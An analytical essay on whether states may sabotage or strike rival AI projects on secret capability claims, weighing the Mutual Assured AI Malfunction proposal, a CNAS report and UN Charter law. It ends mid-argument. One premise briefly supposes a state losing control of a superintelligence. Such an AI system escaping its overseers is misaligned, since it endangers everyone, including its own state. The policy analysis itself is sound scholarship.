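# Preventive action against rival AI projects on claims that cannot be publicly checked, and its effect on the rules against force

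## The rules on force, and what an unverifiable capability claim is

A state that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project may try to stop it, by sabotage or by force, before the rival gains any power from it. Suppose a government's intelligence services report that a rival country is months away from an AI system that would give it decisive power over every other state, and one night the rival's main computing centre stops working. The government announces that it disabled the centre and had no alternative, and that it cannot publish its evidence without exposing the people and methods behind it. Every other government has to decide how to respond, and several of them also have rivals, and intelligence services that could write a similar report.

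The licence effect is the possibility that the act would make a similar one easier for another state to choose or defend. This is separate from whether the government judged its rival correctly. A person could think that it did and still fear what others would do with the example. Strategists have begun to propose sabotage of this kind as standing policy, so the case is less remote than it sounds.

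Preventive action is sabotage or force meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability when no attack is under way or about to begin. Those who take it expect the capability, and perhaps a later attack, and reason that waiting will only make things worse. Pre-emptive action is force against an attack that the acting state believes to be imminent. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's equipment, software or work, usually in secret. The term describes a method, whatever the motive, and some sabotage may fall short of what lawyers call force. Politicians and journalists use "pre-emptive" loosely for all of this, but the law treats an expected attack and an expected capability very differently.

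### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The UN Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council. Customary law also requires the state's response to be necessary and proportionate. This is unwritten law, made by what states generally do in the belief that law requires or permits it.

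The Charter does not define an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave the standard account in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations, and armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It claimed collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was supplying the armed opposition in El Salvador. A reservation in the American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction barred the judges from applying the Charter as a treaty, so they decided the case on customary law. The judgment is therefore an authority on how customary law works as well as on force.

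The Court distinguished the gravest forms of force, which amount to an armed attack, from less grave ones. When one state sends armed bands into another, the test is the operation's "scale and effects". It counts as an armed attack if it would have been one, and not a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. It may still be unlawful, as a use of force or as intervention in another state's affairs, but it does not give the victim state a right of self-defence. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and have no right to respond with force, and the Court held that a third state cannot use force on its behalf.

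Under this scheme, a rival that trains a powerful model has not used force against anyone, and nothing in the Court's range, from arms shipments up to invasion, resembles building a capability. A government that disables the rival's computing centre is much more likely to have used force. A missile strike on the building would plainly qualify. Covert disruption is harder to classify, but it could breach two related rules even if it is not force. One is territorial sovereignty, which the Court treated as a separate ground of wrongdoing. The other is the principle of non-intervention, which prohibits coercion over matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. It is debatable whether silent sabotage counts as coercion, since coercion normally means pressuring a state to change its choice, while sabotage removes the option.

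The Court also held that a state may not exercise collective self-defence on its own assessment of another state's situation. The attacked state must itself conclude and declare that it has suffered an armed attack, and must ask for help. El Salvador made its declaration and request public only in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began, and the Court treated this timing as evidence against the American plea of collective self-defence. A state that disabled an AI project to protect its allies, or humanity at large, would face the same objection.

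### How close an attack must be

If no attack has happened, the legal question is whether a state may use force before one does. The usual reference point is the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using to supply rebels in Upper Canada. In December 1837, a force from that British colony crossed into the United States and burned it. The diplomatic correspondence that followed produced a test for when such action is lawful. The need to act must be "instant, overwhelming", with no other way to meet the danger and no time to weigh the decision.

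Few governments have kept to such a strict reading. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes two senses of imminence now in use. In the temporal sense, an attack is imminent when it is on its way. In the contextual sense, it is imminent when the state faces the last window of opportunity to avert it, even if the attack would come later. The contextual sense would appeal to the government in the AI case, because "months from decisive power" is a claim about a closing window. But the window has to be the last chance to avert an armed attack, and a rival that will soon be overwhelmingly strong will not necessarily attack.

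States disagree about whether even the temporal sense is good law. The United States and some others accept anticipatory self-defence, the legal term for the case for pre-emptive force. Others hold to the words of Article 51, under which an armed attack must occur. The drafting history gives the American side some support. The chapter *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, in *The Inherent Right of Self-Defence in International Law*, concludes from the preparatory papers that the states of 1945 meant to carry the existing right into the Charter and protect it from impairment. Both sides can cite the Nicaragua judgment. The Court reasoned that Article 51 makes sense only if a customary right already existed, which supports the view that the older and wider right survived. It also wrote that a state must have been the victim of an armed attack before it may use the right, which supports the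 opposite view. The Court declined to rule on imminent attacks because neither party had raised the point.

Preventive action is less divisive. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, says that the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence and that most states and experts reject it. Israel's declared policy of striking its adversaries' nuclear facilities is the nearest thing to a standing exception. *Preemptive and Preventive Wars* (2025), a commentary by Juan Zahir Naranjo Cáceres and Shannon Brincat for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that preventive strikes have no legal basis, because nobody can establish that a predicted attack would ever have come and because the Charter leaves the judgement of such threats to the Security Council. The first reason is a little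 too broad, since troops massed on a border might also turn back. The difference is one of degree, as massed troops are more visible evidence of an attack. The second reason is legally sounder, though it is little help to a state whose rival holds a veto on the Council.

So most of the law would be against the government in the AI case, whichever side other states take in the older dispute. If it acted anyway, lawyers would have to ask how its action had affected the law.

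### What a breach does to the rule

States make and change customary international law through a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) sets out these two elements. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. It needs no minimum duration, although the commentary rules out "instant custom". Practice includes statements as well as physical acts, so a diplomatic protest counts. Silence can count as acceptance if a state knew of the practice, had time to react and had reason to. Confidential conduct doesn't count until other states learn of it. The conclusions are guidance, not a treaty. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted them, and the General Assembly took note of them in December 2018, according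 to the Commission's *Identification of customary international law*.

Breaches of a rule do not automatically count as practice against it. In paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice did not require perfect compliance. It was enough that states generally followed the rule and generally treated departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. The Court added that when a state appears to break a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, its attitude confirms the rule whether or not the defence is valid, because a state that pleads an exception concedes that it needed one.

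Paragraph 207 covers the opposite case. If a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception, and other states share the view in principle, the claim might tend to change the law. The Court found that states supporting rebels abroad had not made such a claim. They had given other reasons for their support, so the principle of non-intervention stood.

In the AI case, the effect on the rules against force depends largely on what the attacking government tells the Security Council. It might invoke Article 51 and say that an attack was imminent. It would then be upholding the ban on force by claiming an exception to it, even if its intelligence was wrong. Or it might say that the law must allow a state to stop a rival from acquiring decisive power. That would be a proposal for a new rule, and the responses of other governments would determine how widely it was accepted.

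There are reasons not to rely too heavily on paragraph 186. The Court referred to exceptions "contained within the rule itself", but states would be disputing whether self-defence covers a feared capability. A government can cite Article 51 while using "imminent" to mean "possible before long", which keeps the rule's wording but changes its meaning. D'Alessandra observes that the notion of imminence has already evolved a good deal through state practice and the legal views states have expressed. A breach can therefore confirm that force needs a justification while loosening the standard for what counts as one. The Court also required that practice confirm the legal beliefs states profess, so a rule that every government affirmed but many ignored would eventually fail the Court's test.

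### What it means to call a claim unverifiable

The government's announcement contains a capability claim, which is an assertion that a rival has, or will soon have, a dangerous capability. People who argue about such claims tend to confuse three questions: whether the rival was months from decisive power, whether the government knew that or was guessing, and whether anyone else can check the claim.

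The claim is hard to verify because it is mostly a forecast. Someone could in principle check whether a country has a certain weapon today, but whether its AI project would have produced decisive power by the spring depends on how the work would have gone and what the finished system could have done against opponents who were also making progress. If sabotage succeeds, no one can find out, and the state that acted can always say it was just in time.

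Knowing something requires good grounds as well as a true belief. A government that overrates one stolen document may happen to be right about a rival's project, and one that reasons carefully from good sources may be wrong. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a state believed its own claim, and the Nicaragua judgment gives an example of the evidence they can use. The United States never sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires, although it had argued in the Council that failing to report contradicted a claim of collective self-defence. The judges took the missing report as evidence that American conduct did not match the professed conviction that the United States was acting in collective self-defence. They also noted that El Salvador and its neighbours had not behaved as if they were under armed attack at the relevant time. Such evidence can help show whether a state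 was sincere, but not whether its belief was correct.

A claim is publicly unverifiable when it rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, whether or not it is true. This is a matter of degree, since a government may show its files only to allies or a few legislators. Those who see the files may not be persuaded. In the 2026 war on Iran, US lawmakers who had been briefed on the intelligence said it contained no evidence of an imminent threat. D'Alessandra places the burden of justification on the state that uses force, and reads Article 51 as requiring a compelling legal case. But the Article's text requires only a report, sets no standard of proof, and does not oblige a state to reveal its sources.

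A state also may not use force to collect the proof. Britain claimed something like that right in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after its navy had swept Albanian waters for mines to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The Court rejected the claim and remarked that such a right would in practice belong to the most powerful states. A government that wants to prove what a rival is doing in its laboratories has to rely on consent, spies, or what it can see from outside.

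Whether the claim was true and whether the government knew it matter for judging whether the sabotage was wise or excusable. Whether anyone can check the claim affects how the rest of the world can use the sabotage as an example. A third country cannot tell a government that knows its claim is true but cannot show it from one that is guessing or lying.

### Signs that a norm is weakening

Norm erosion is the weakening of a shared rule. It is a looser idea than legal change, because a rule can lose much of its influence on behaviour long before any court would find that another rule has replaced it. The evidence used to establish customary law suggests four signs to look for in a historical case.

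- Similar acts become more frequent. Custom rests on general and consistent practice, and a rule can absorb a few breaches more easily than a steady run of them.
- Other states reuse the justification. This is the closest match to paragraph 207, under which a new exception gains force when other states share it in principle. It is also the most direct evidence of a licence effect, particularly when the later state cites the earlier one by name.
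- Third states condemn the act less. The Court's test for a surviving rule is that others treat departures as breaches, and silence from states that knew and could have spoken may count as acceptance.
- Actors stop hiding the act or making excuses for it. A state that conceals what it did, or pleads an exception, still behaves as though the rule binds it.

None of these signs reliably shows whether the rule is weakening. Attacks may become more common simply because there are more targets. Other states may react mildly because they depend on the attacker for trade or protection, and the United Nations commentary accepts that a state can have reasons for silence unrelated to legality. Secrecy is the hardest sign to interpret, since a state may hide an operation to avoid retaliation or to use the same method again, without considering the law. Under the Court's reasoning in paragraph 186, a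 government that admits an attack and pleads self-defence confirms the rule. An admission is more worrying when the government sees no need to offer a legal justification.

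## The case for acting first and letting the rules adapt

A defender of preventive action can admit that it would strain the rules on force and argue that the rules should give way, because the states that wrote them in 1945 did not imagine a technology that might give one country power over all the others. The most developed version of this view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI.

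Under MAIM, a state would be discouraged from seeking AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM is partly a description of the present, since its proposers think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers already face this deterrent, whether or not anyone has announced a policy.

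### The steps of the argument

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, restated the case in September 2025 in reply to critics. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set it out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would supply a state with superhuman scientists and engineers. A state with sole control of it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence.
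2. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.
3. A state might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, including its allies.
4. A decisive lead could open quickly. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI systems. A country that began it a few months ahead could end up out of reach.
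5. National security officials understand this, or soon will.
6. They can do something about it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.
7. States will therefore disable a threatening project instead of waiting for it to finish, and a state that expects this has a reason not to start one.

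A legal difficulty for this argument is that a rival about to become overwhelmingly strong may never attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that a state at another's mercy cannot safely wait to find out. They call acting first pre-emption, though lawyers would call it prevention.

It is unclear how much power superintelligence would bring, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists arguments on both sides. One is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because it would have to neutralise a rival's weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. A defender of MAIM can answer that governments do not need certainty before they act on a threat to their survival. That is true, but it makes for a very permissive rule, because a great many projects would qualify for sabotage if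 a modest chance of dominance were enough to justify it.

MAIM's escalation ladder runs from spying and covert interference up to open physical attack on data centres. A state would start with the mildest steps, so that its rival could register the objection and change course. Hendrycks and Khoja add several measures meant to prevent panic, including talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and inspections or other ways of verifying what goes on inside data centres. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A project that is hidden and beyond reach leaves frightened rivals with few mild options.

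The advice about hardening creates a problem of evidence, though. If a state hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would count that as ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But companies have ordinary reasons to protect expensive equipment and trade secrets, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves complain that most labs do it poorly. A country that improved its labs' security could find a rival citing the improvement as evidence of belligerence.

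### Who is the aggressor?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that the threat to sabotage a rival's programme is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and could even count as an act of war. In their view, a state that threatens to sabotage the bid is defending itself and preserving some balance of power.

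This reply is persuasive when a government has openly set out to dominate everyone else. It is less persuasive when a company trains a better model to sell it and the country's leaders have no particular plan for it. Hendrycks and Khoja can still object that the company's project might get out of control, but the charge of aggression no longer fits. Sabotage would be closer to putting out a neighbour's fire against the neighbour's wishes. That may also be justified, but on different grounds, and a state that relied on them would need to show that the danger was real.

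The reply also understates how serious the charge of coercion is in law. Silent sabotage may escape the ban on intervention because it puts no pressure on a rival. That defence is not available for MAIM, which is supposed to work through pressure. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also covers threats, so a declared policy of striking data centres would be in tension with the Charter even before any strike.

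Rehman and his colleagues also worry about escalation, because a state with poor intelligence might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, points to the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress at all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race. States that could not see each other's projects would be tempted to attack early with or without MAIM, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders. On this view, states are already tempted to attack, and MAIM gives them intermediate steps, signals and a way to back down.

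Whether MAIM is an improvement depends on what governments would do if nobody had proposed it. If they would attack anyway, orderly escalation is better than disorderly escalation. If they would mostly have watched and competed, the proposal gives them a reason to attack and a vocabulary for doing so. Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, who have all criticised MAIM, doubt that states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones.

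The public evidence on China gives that answer little support. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy outlet, finds little sign that the Chinese state sees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the human level across most tasks, as a serious threat that calls for extreme measures, though it allows that Beijing may be covertly committed to getting there first. Even if Beijing's analysts are alert, a cyber command's mandate explains only why it would prepare an option, and ordering an attack on a nuclear power is a very different decision.

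### Would the threat deter anyone?

Some critics doubt that MAIM would work. Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very fast if AI systems began improving AI. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear idea of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard, because under MAD a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables the rival's project before any attack. They say the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the sabotage.

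The lower rungs of the escalation ladder are supposed to communicate rising discomfort, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalations can themselves signal that a rival has crossed a line. But the signal is lost if engineers cannot tell an attack from a hardware fault, or do not know which of several rivals was responsible. Untraceable sabotage may still slow a project down, but it is a poor way to negotiate.

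Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A state that halts its programme in response to the threat loses roughly what it would lose if it carried on and a rival sabotaged the programme, so it may as well carry on. Abecassis makes a similar argument. In symbols, let *V* be what sole control of superintelligence is worth to a state, *C* the cost of the project, and *q* the chance that the project survives sabotage. Considering only these factors, the state should go ahead whenever *qV* is greater than *C*. The threat of sabotage lowers *q*, and the need to defend against it raises *C*. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the second effect when they say that hardening would use up part of a rival's research budget.

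But the case for MAIM assumes that *V* is enormous. If sole control were worth a thousand times the cost of the project, a state would gain on average by starting a project with only a one-in-five-hundred chance of survival. The more seriously one takes the danger that motivates MAIM, the harder it is to deter a state with the loss of its project alone. Deterrence then has to depend on factors this calculation omits, such as the risk of a wider war or a credible promise that other states will hold back too.

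Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would press on at all costs against the robust response they describe. They add that MAIM would be useful even if one did, because threats tied to the riskiest methods could push a rival toward safer ones. That may be true, but the effect on the rules against force depends heavily on whether the threat succeeds. If it does, there is no attack for anyone to copy or excuse, but if it fails, MAIM in practice means a series of real attacks, and the government behind each one will have to justify it or stay silent.

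The critics also say that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds announced in advance that would provoke sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, the intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and the IAPS list also suggests that China would probably have time to notice an American lead growing at that speed, barring a sudden breakthrough. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have left open which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure might draw a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts also routinely enforce vague words like "reasonable".

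"Reasonable" works as a standard in court because a judge who is not a party to the dispute decides what it means, and later judges can consult the decision. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened decides whether a rival has crossed the line, probably on secret evidence. Vagueness may help deter a cautious rival, but it also makes the justification easy for other states to use, since almost any advanced project could fall under it.

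### What the CNAS report recommends

In August 2026 the idea of stopping a rival's AI project appeared in the recommendations of *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a well-known Washington think tank. Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He doubts that whoever built it would automatically dominate, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. He describes China's approach as messy, with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities but not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

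The report makes nine recommendations. It recommends holding a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also calls for diplomatic channels with China, with AGI on the agenda. None of the recommendations mentions military strikes, and participants in the exercise could conclude that intervention is a bad idea.

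Stokes discusses options that go beyond his recommendations. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that conventional munitions could destroy data centres. According to a French trade-press account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

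The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (Yam News), in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), reports that Stokes told an online event a week after publication that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed options from diplomacy to physical strikes, and conceded that strikes could draw the two countries into general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over what they might be used for.

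Headline writers dropped most of this. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the headline on Collins (2026), presented a contingency as advice. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was closer to what Stokes had said. An entry marked as AI-generated in the incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the whole report as suggesting strikes (*US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, 2026). Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, responded to the distorted coverage by saying that China should treat any such strike as a declaration of war.

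Stokes's remark about intelligence deserves more attention than the bombs. A government that decides in peacetime what evidence it would need before acting is less likely, in a crisis, to fit the evidence to a decision it has already made. But it would set that standard itself and probably keep it secret, so other states could not tell whether it had been met.

The CNAS exercise also uses a looser trigger than MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja, the leading advocates of sabotage, single out fully autonomous AI research and dismiss "AGI" as a vacuous threshold that could not usefully shape a rival's expectations. Within about a year of their essay, the proposed ground for considering intervention had widened to AGI, though Stokes himself warns that its arrival might be neither distinct nor observable.

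### Which rule would replace the present one?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect law and diplomacy to change in response to the danger. "Norms will adapt to strategic realities," they write, and they ask how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. They think that once officials grasp what superintelligence means, states will have little trouble justifying, at home or abroad, the disruption of a rival's bid for it.

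Some adaptation is already visible among people who write about AI. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote in *Time* magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, recalls people insisting that the article was among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy, and pointing to the mockery it drew as proof. In 2025 a former head of Google co-authored a paper that mentions strikes on data centres as a possibility, and in 2026 the think tank CNAS recommended an exercise on intervention. The range of respectable discussion has therefore widened. Custom, however, depends on what states do and accept, so a think tank's report does not change it by itself.

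MAD is a less helpful precedent for MAIM than it looks. MAIM needs governments to accept a right to destroy a rival's weapons programme before it produces anything, whereas under MAD they came to tolerate only their own vulnerability to weapons that a rival already had. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption. Their example of pre-emption, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, remains bitterly disputed.

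The content of the new norm also matters. The broadest version would let any state disable a project that it believes threatens its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that artificial superintelligence projects are disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". Applied evenly, the rule would let Russia or China disable an American data centre based only on its own perception of a threat. It is hard to imagine any American administration agreeing to that.

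A narrower rule would permit sabotage only against an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering the next generation. They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, quoting two executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both companies are based in San Francisco, so by their account the first project to start a recursion might well be American, and the rule would then permit other states to sabotage it.

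To their credit, the two authors do not exempt their own country. They describe MAIM in terms of any state's bid for dominance, use distrust of American promises as their example, and want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". But governments might not be able to accept MAIM, because an American president would have to tell voters that foreign sabotage of a leading American company was legitimate, or at least tolerable.

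The CNAS recommendations are one-sided, as is natural in advice to Washington. They call for the United States to rehearse stopping China but do not cover how it should respond if Chinese planners rehearsed the same thing. Yet the "laggard state" in the passages Wilkins quotes could be any country. Wilkins takes it to mean the United States after a Chinese breakthrough, but American labs are in the lead, so China now fits the description. Stokes defended stealing Chinese AGI technology on legal and normative grounds by citing China's own alleged record of stealing American intellectual property. This is a small example of the licence effect, and China could use the same argument against the United States.

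Yudkowsky's proposal implies a different rule. He wanted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI work everywhere, including in the United States, with force as a last resort against anyone who defied it. A state that accepted this would give up its own projects to stop those of others, and would enforce a shared prohibition instead of its private judgement. The rule is reciprocal, but it needs an agreement that does not exist.

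Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar outcome, with inspections, verified limits and red lines that states refine together. They think a deterrence regime is the realistic way to get there, because states will not hurry to open their data centres without a strong reason. The threats would therefore come before the inspections, and in the meantime each state would apply the broad rule on evidence it kept to itself.

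## The case that acting first gives every state the same licence

Opponents of preventive action worry less about whether any one state would judge its rivals' projects well than about how many states could claim to be doing so. Their argument is older than the dispute about AI. For a rival's AI project it runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that justifies force appeals to a rule. Few other governments would accept "we may do this because of who we are", so it has to argue that any state in its position could have done the same.
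2. Its position, in the AI case, is that it believes a rival will soon have a dangerous capability, and its evidence for the belief is secret.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a sincere claim of this kind from a pretext, because a government with a thick intelligence file and a government with an empty one would make the same announcement.
4. A state with weak evidence, or none, can therefore use the same words at no greater cost.
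5. Governments that accepted the words from one state would have no consistent reason to reject them from another.
6. To accept the justification once is therefore to make it available to every state.

The conclusion is about what states could say without contradicting themselves. The six steps do not show that a second state would act, or that it would hold back if it had no consistent justification to offer.

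The step most open to doubt is the claim that a government risks no more by lying than by telling the truth. An announcement gives outsiders information only if a government without evidence would be less likely to make it. Lying is usually risky, since a false claim that a neighbour has a weapon may be exposed when someone looks for the weapon. Falsely claiming that a rival is months from decisive AI is safer, because the sabotage that follows also destroys the best test of the claim. The government still risks that officials will leak, that allies who saw the evidence will say it was weak, and that other states won't believe it next time. But these consequences tend to come after other governments have had to respond.

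### Annan and the High-level Panel

The best-known statements of this argument came from the United Nations after the invasion of Iraq. In his *Address to the General Assembly* (2003), Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, feared that the logic of striking early, if states adopted it, could set precedents for the "unilateral and lawless use of force, with or without justification". He was responding to people who argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction could come without warning, or from a clandestine group. They concluded that states had a right and even an obligation to strike on other states' territory while the weapons were still in development, without waiting for the Security Council to agree. The UN's press release, *Adoption of policy of pre-emption could result in proliferation* (2003), used "pre-emption" loosely to describe this policy.

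The German broadcaster DW called the speech Annan's strongest denunciation yet of the Bush doctrine, President George W. Bush's policy of preventive war, and reported sustained applause. DW quoted him as saying "with or without credible justification", but the UN's text of the speech as delivered does not include "credible". In either wording, Annan was warning about states with good reasons as well as those with bad ones, because both would add to the number of governments acting alone.

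Annan was talking about a doctrine, the general right that the United States had claimed. A government that disabled one computing centre and called the case unique would be claiming less. He also told the delegates that denouncing unilateral action was not enough, because some states felt uniquely vulnerable and would go on acting alone until collective action dealt with their fears. People who favour sabotaging AI projects could agree with nearly all of that part of the speech.

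He announced a High-level Panel to study the problem. Its report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), treats prevention more precisely. The panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It then asked whether a state may also act alone against a threat that is not imminent, such as a hostile government's acquisition of the means to make nuclear weapons. It fairly presented the case for allowing this, which is that some harms are so great that waiting is too risky, and that an early strike may do less damage than a late one, for instance by avoiding the fallout from a working reactor.

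It answered that a government with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for considering force again.

That reasoning about time fits AI badly, because the advocates of sabotage fear that the chance to prevent an attack will disappear before the attack is imminent, perhaps within months once AI systems do the research on their own successors. A government that believed this would not think it had time for containment. The panel's other reason, which does not depend on timing, was that in a world full of perceived threats, the danger to the global order was too great to accept unilateral preventive action as lawful. "Allowing one to so act is to allow all," it wrote. If anything, a short window makes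 this danger worse, since every frightened state would have the same reason to hurry.

The panel also wanted credible evidence of both capability and specific intent before anyone took preventive action, even with the Council's approval. Claims about a rival's AI project usually concern capability alone.

Brent Scowcroft, a national security adviser to two Republican presidents, sat on the panel, so it was hardly a group hostile to American power. Foreign Policy In Focus' *101 steps toward a more secure world* quotes him as saying that none of its recommendations would "unduly constrain American freedom to act". He may have thought that the United States would never need to fight a preventive war without the Council's approval, or he may have expected Washington to go ahead anyway if the need arose.

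The argument depends on how other states respond, because the panel's sentence is about "allowing" an act. If a state sabotages a rival and all other states call the act unlawful, they have not allowed it, and the rule could survive intact under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case.

### The response to the strikes on Iran

After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, a group of scholars made the same case in a petition. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), by the lawyer Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont, argues that accepting the plea of anticipatory self-defence would "empower States to act as judge, jury and executioner" over threats they merely perceive. It adds that if force can overturn nuclear agreements, other states have less reason to keep their own.

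By 1 July the petition had only fifteen signatories, among them a former Iranian representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and two academics from Iranian institutions. It is therefore weak evidence of what international lawyers in general think, though the argument does not depend on who signed it. The petition also records that, a few days into the Israeli campaign, the head of the IAEA said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Outsiders could compare that statement with Israel's claims about warhead plans and detonation systems. No agency inspects AI laboratories, so there would be even less of a check on the judgement of a state that acted against one.

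The petition quotes condemnations of Israel for the 2025 attack from the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 120 members, and from the 57 states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation. Reactions seem to have been milder when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. According to *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, the Security Council's emergency session produced little legal criticism. Russia and China objected, as expected, but among the other states only Colombia carefully framed its statement around the ban on force. Others urged respect for international law in general terms without saying whether the attack had broken it.

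Chatham House concluded that the United States had created "multiple potential precedents which others may follow in different circumstances". It published this on 1 March, the day after the Council met, so the conclusion is a forecast. Chatham House also says that regional powers have already behaved similarly, but this does not prove that they were following an example.

### One justification, four speakers

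A specific text makes it easier to see who could use the precedent. Suppose a government has disabled a rival's AI project and issues this statement:

> Our intelligence services concluded that our rival's AI project would soon have given it power we could not resist. We could not trust its promises, and it would not accept limits we could verify. This was our last chance to act. Publishing our evidence would endanger our sources.

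The statement names no country. Anyone can put different ones into it and ask which sentences would still be true.

The United States would have the most trouble with the opening sentence. American labs are ahead, so a Chinese project could soon overpower the United States only if a breakthrough put it ahead. An American president might sincerely believe this had happened and truthfully say that Washington distrusts Beijing's promises. The claim that China refused all limits would be harder to defend. 蕃新聞 reported in early September 2026 that the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for later that month, while headlines about bombing Chinese data centres were circulating.

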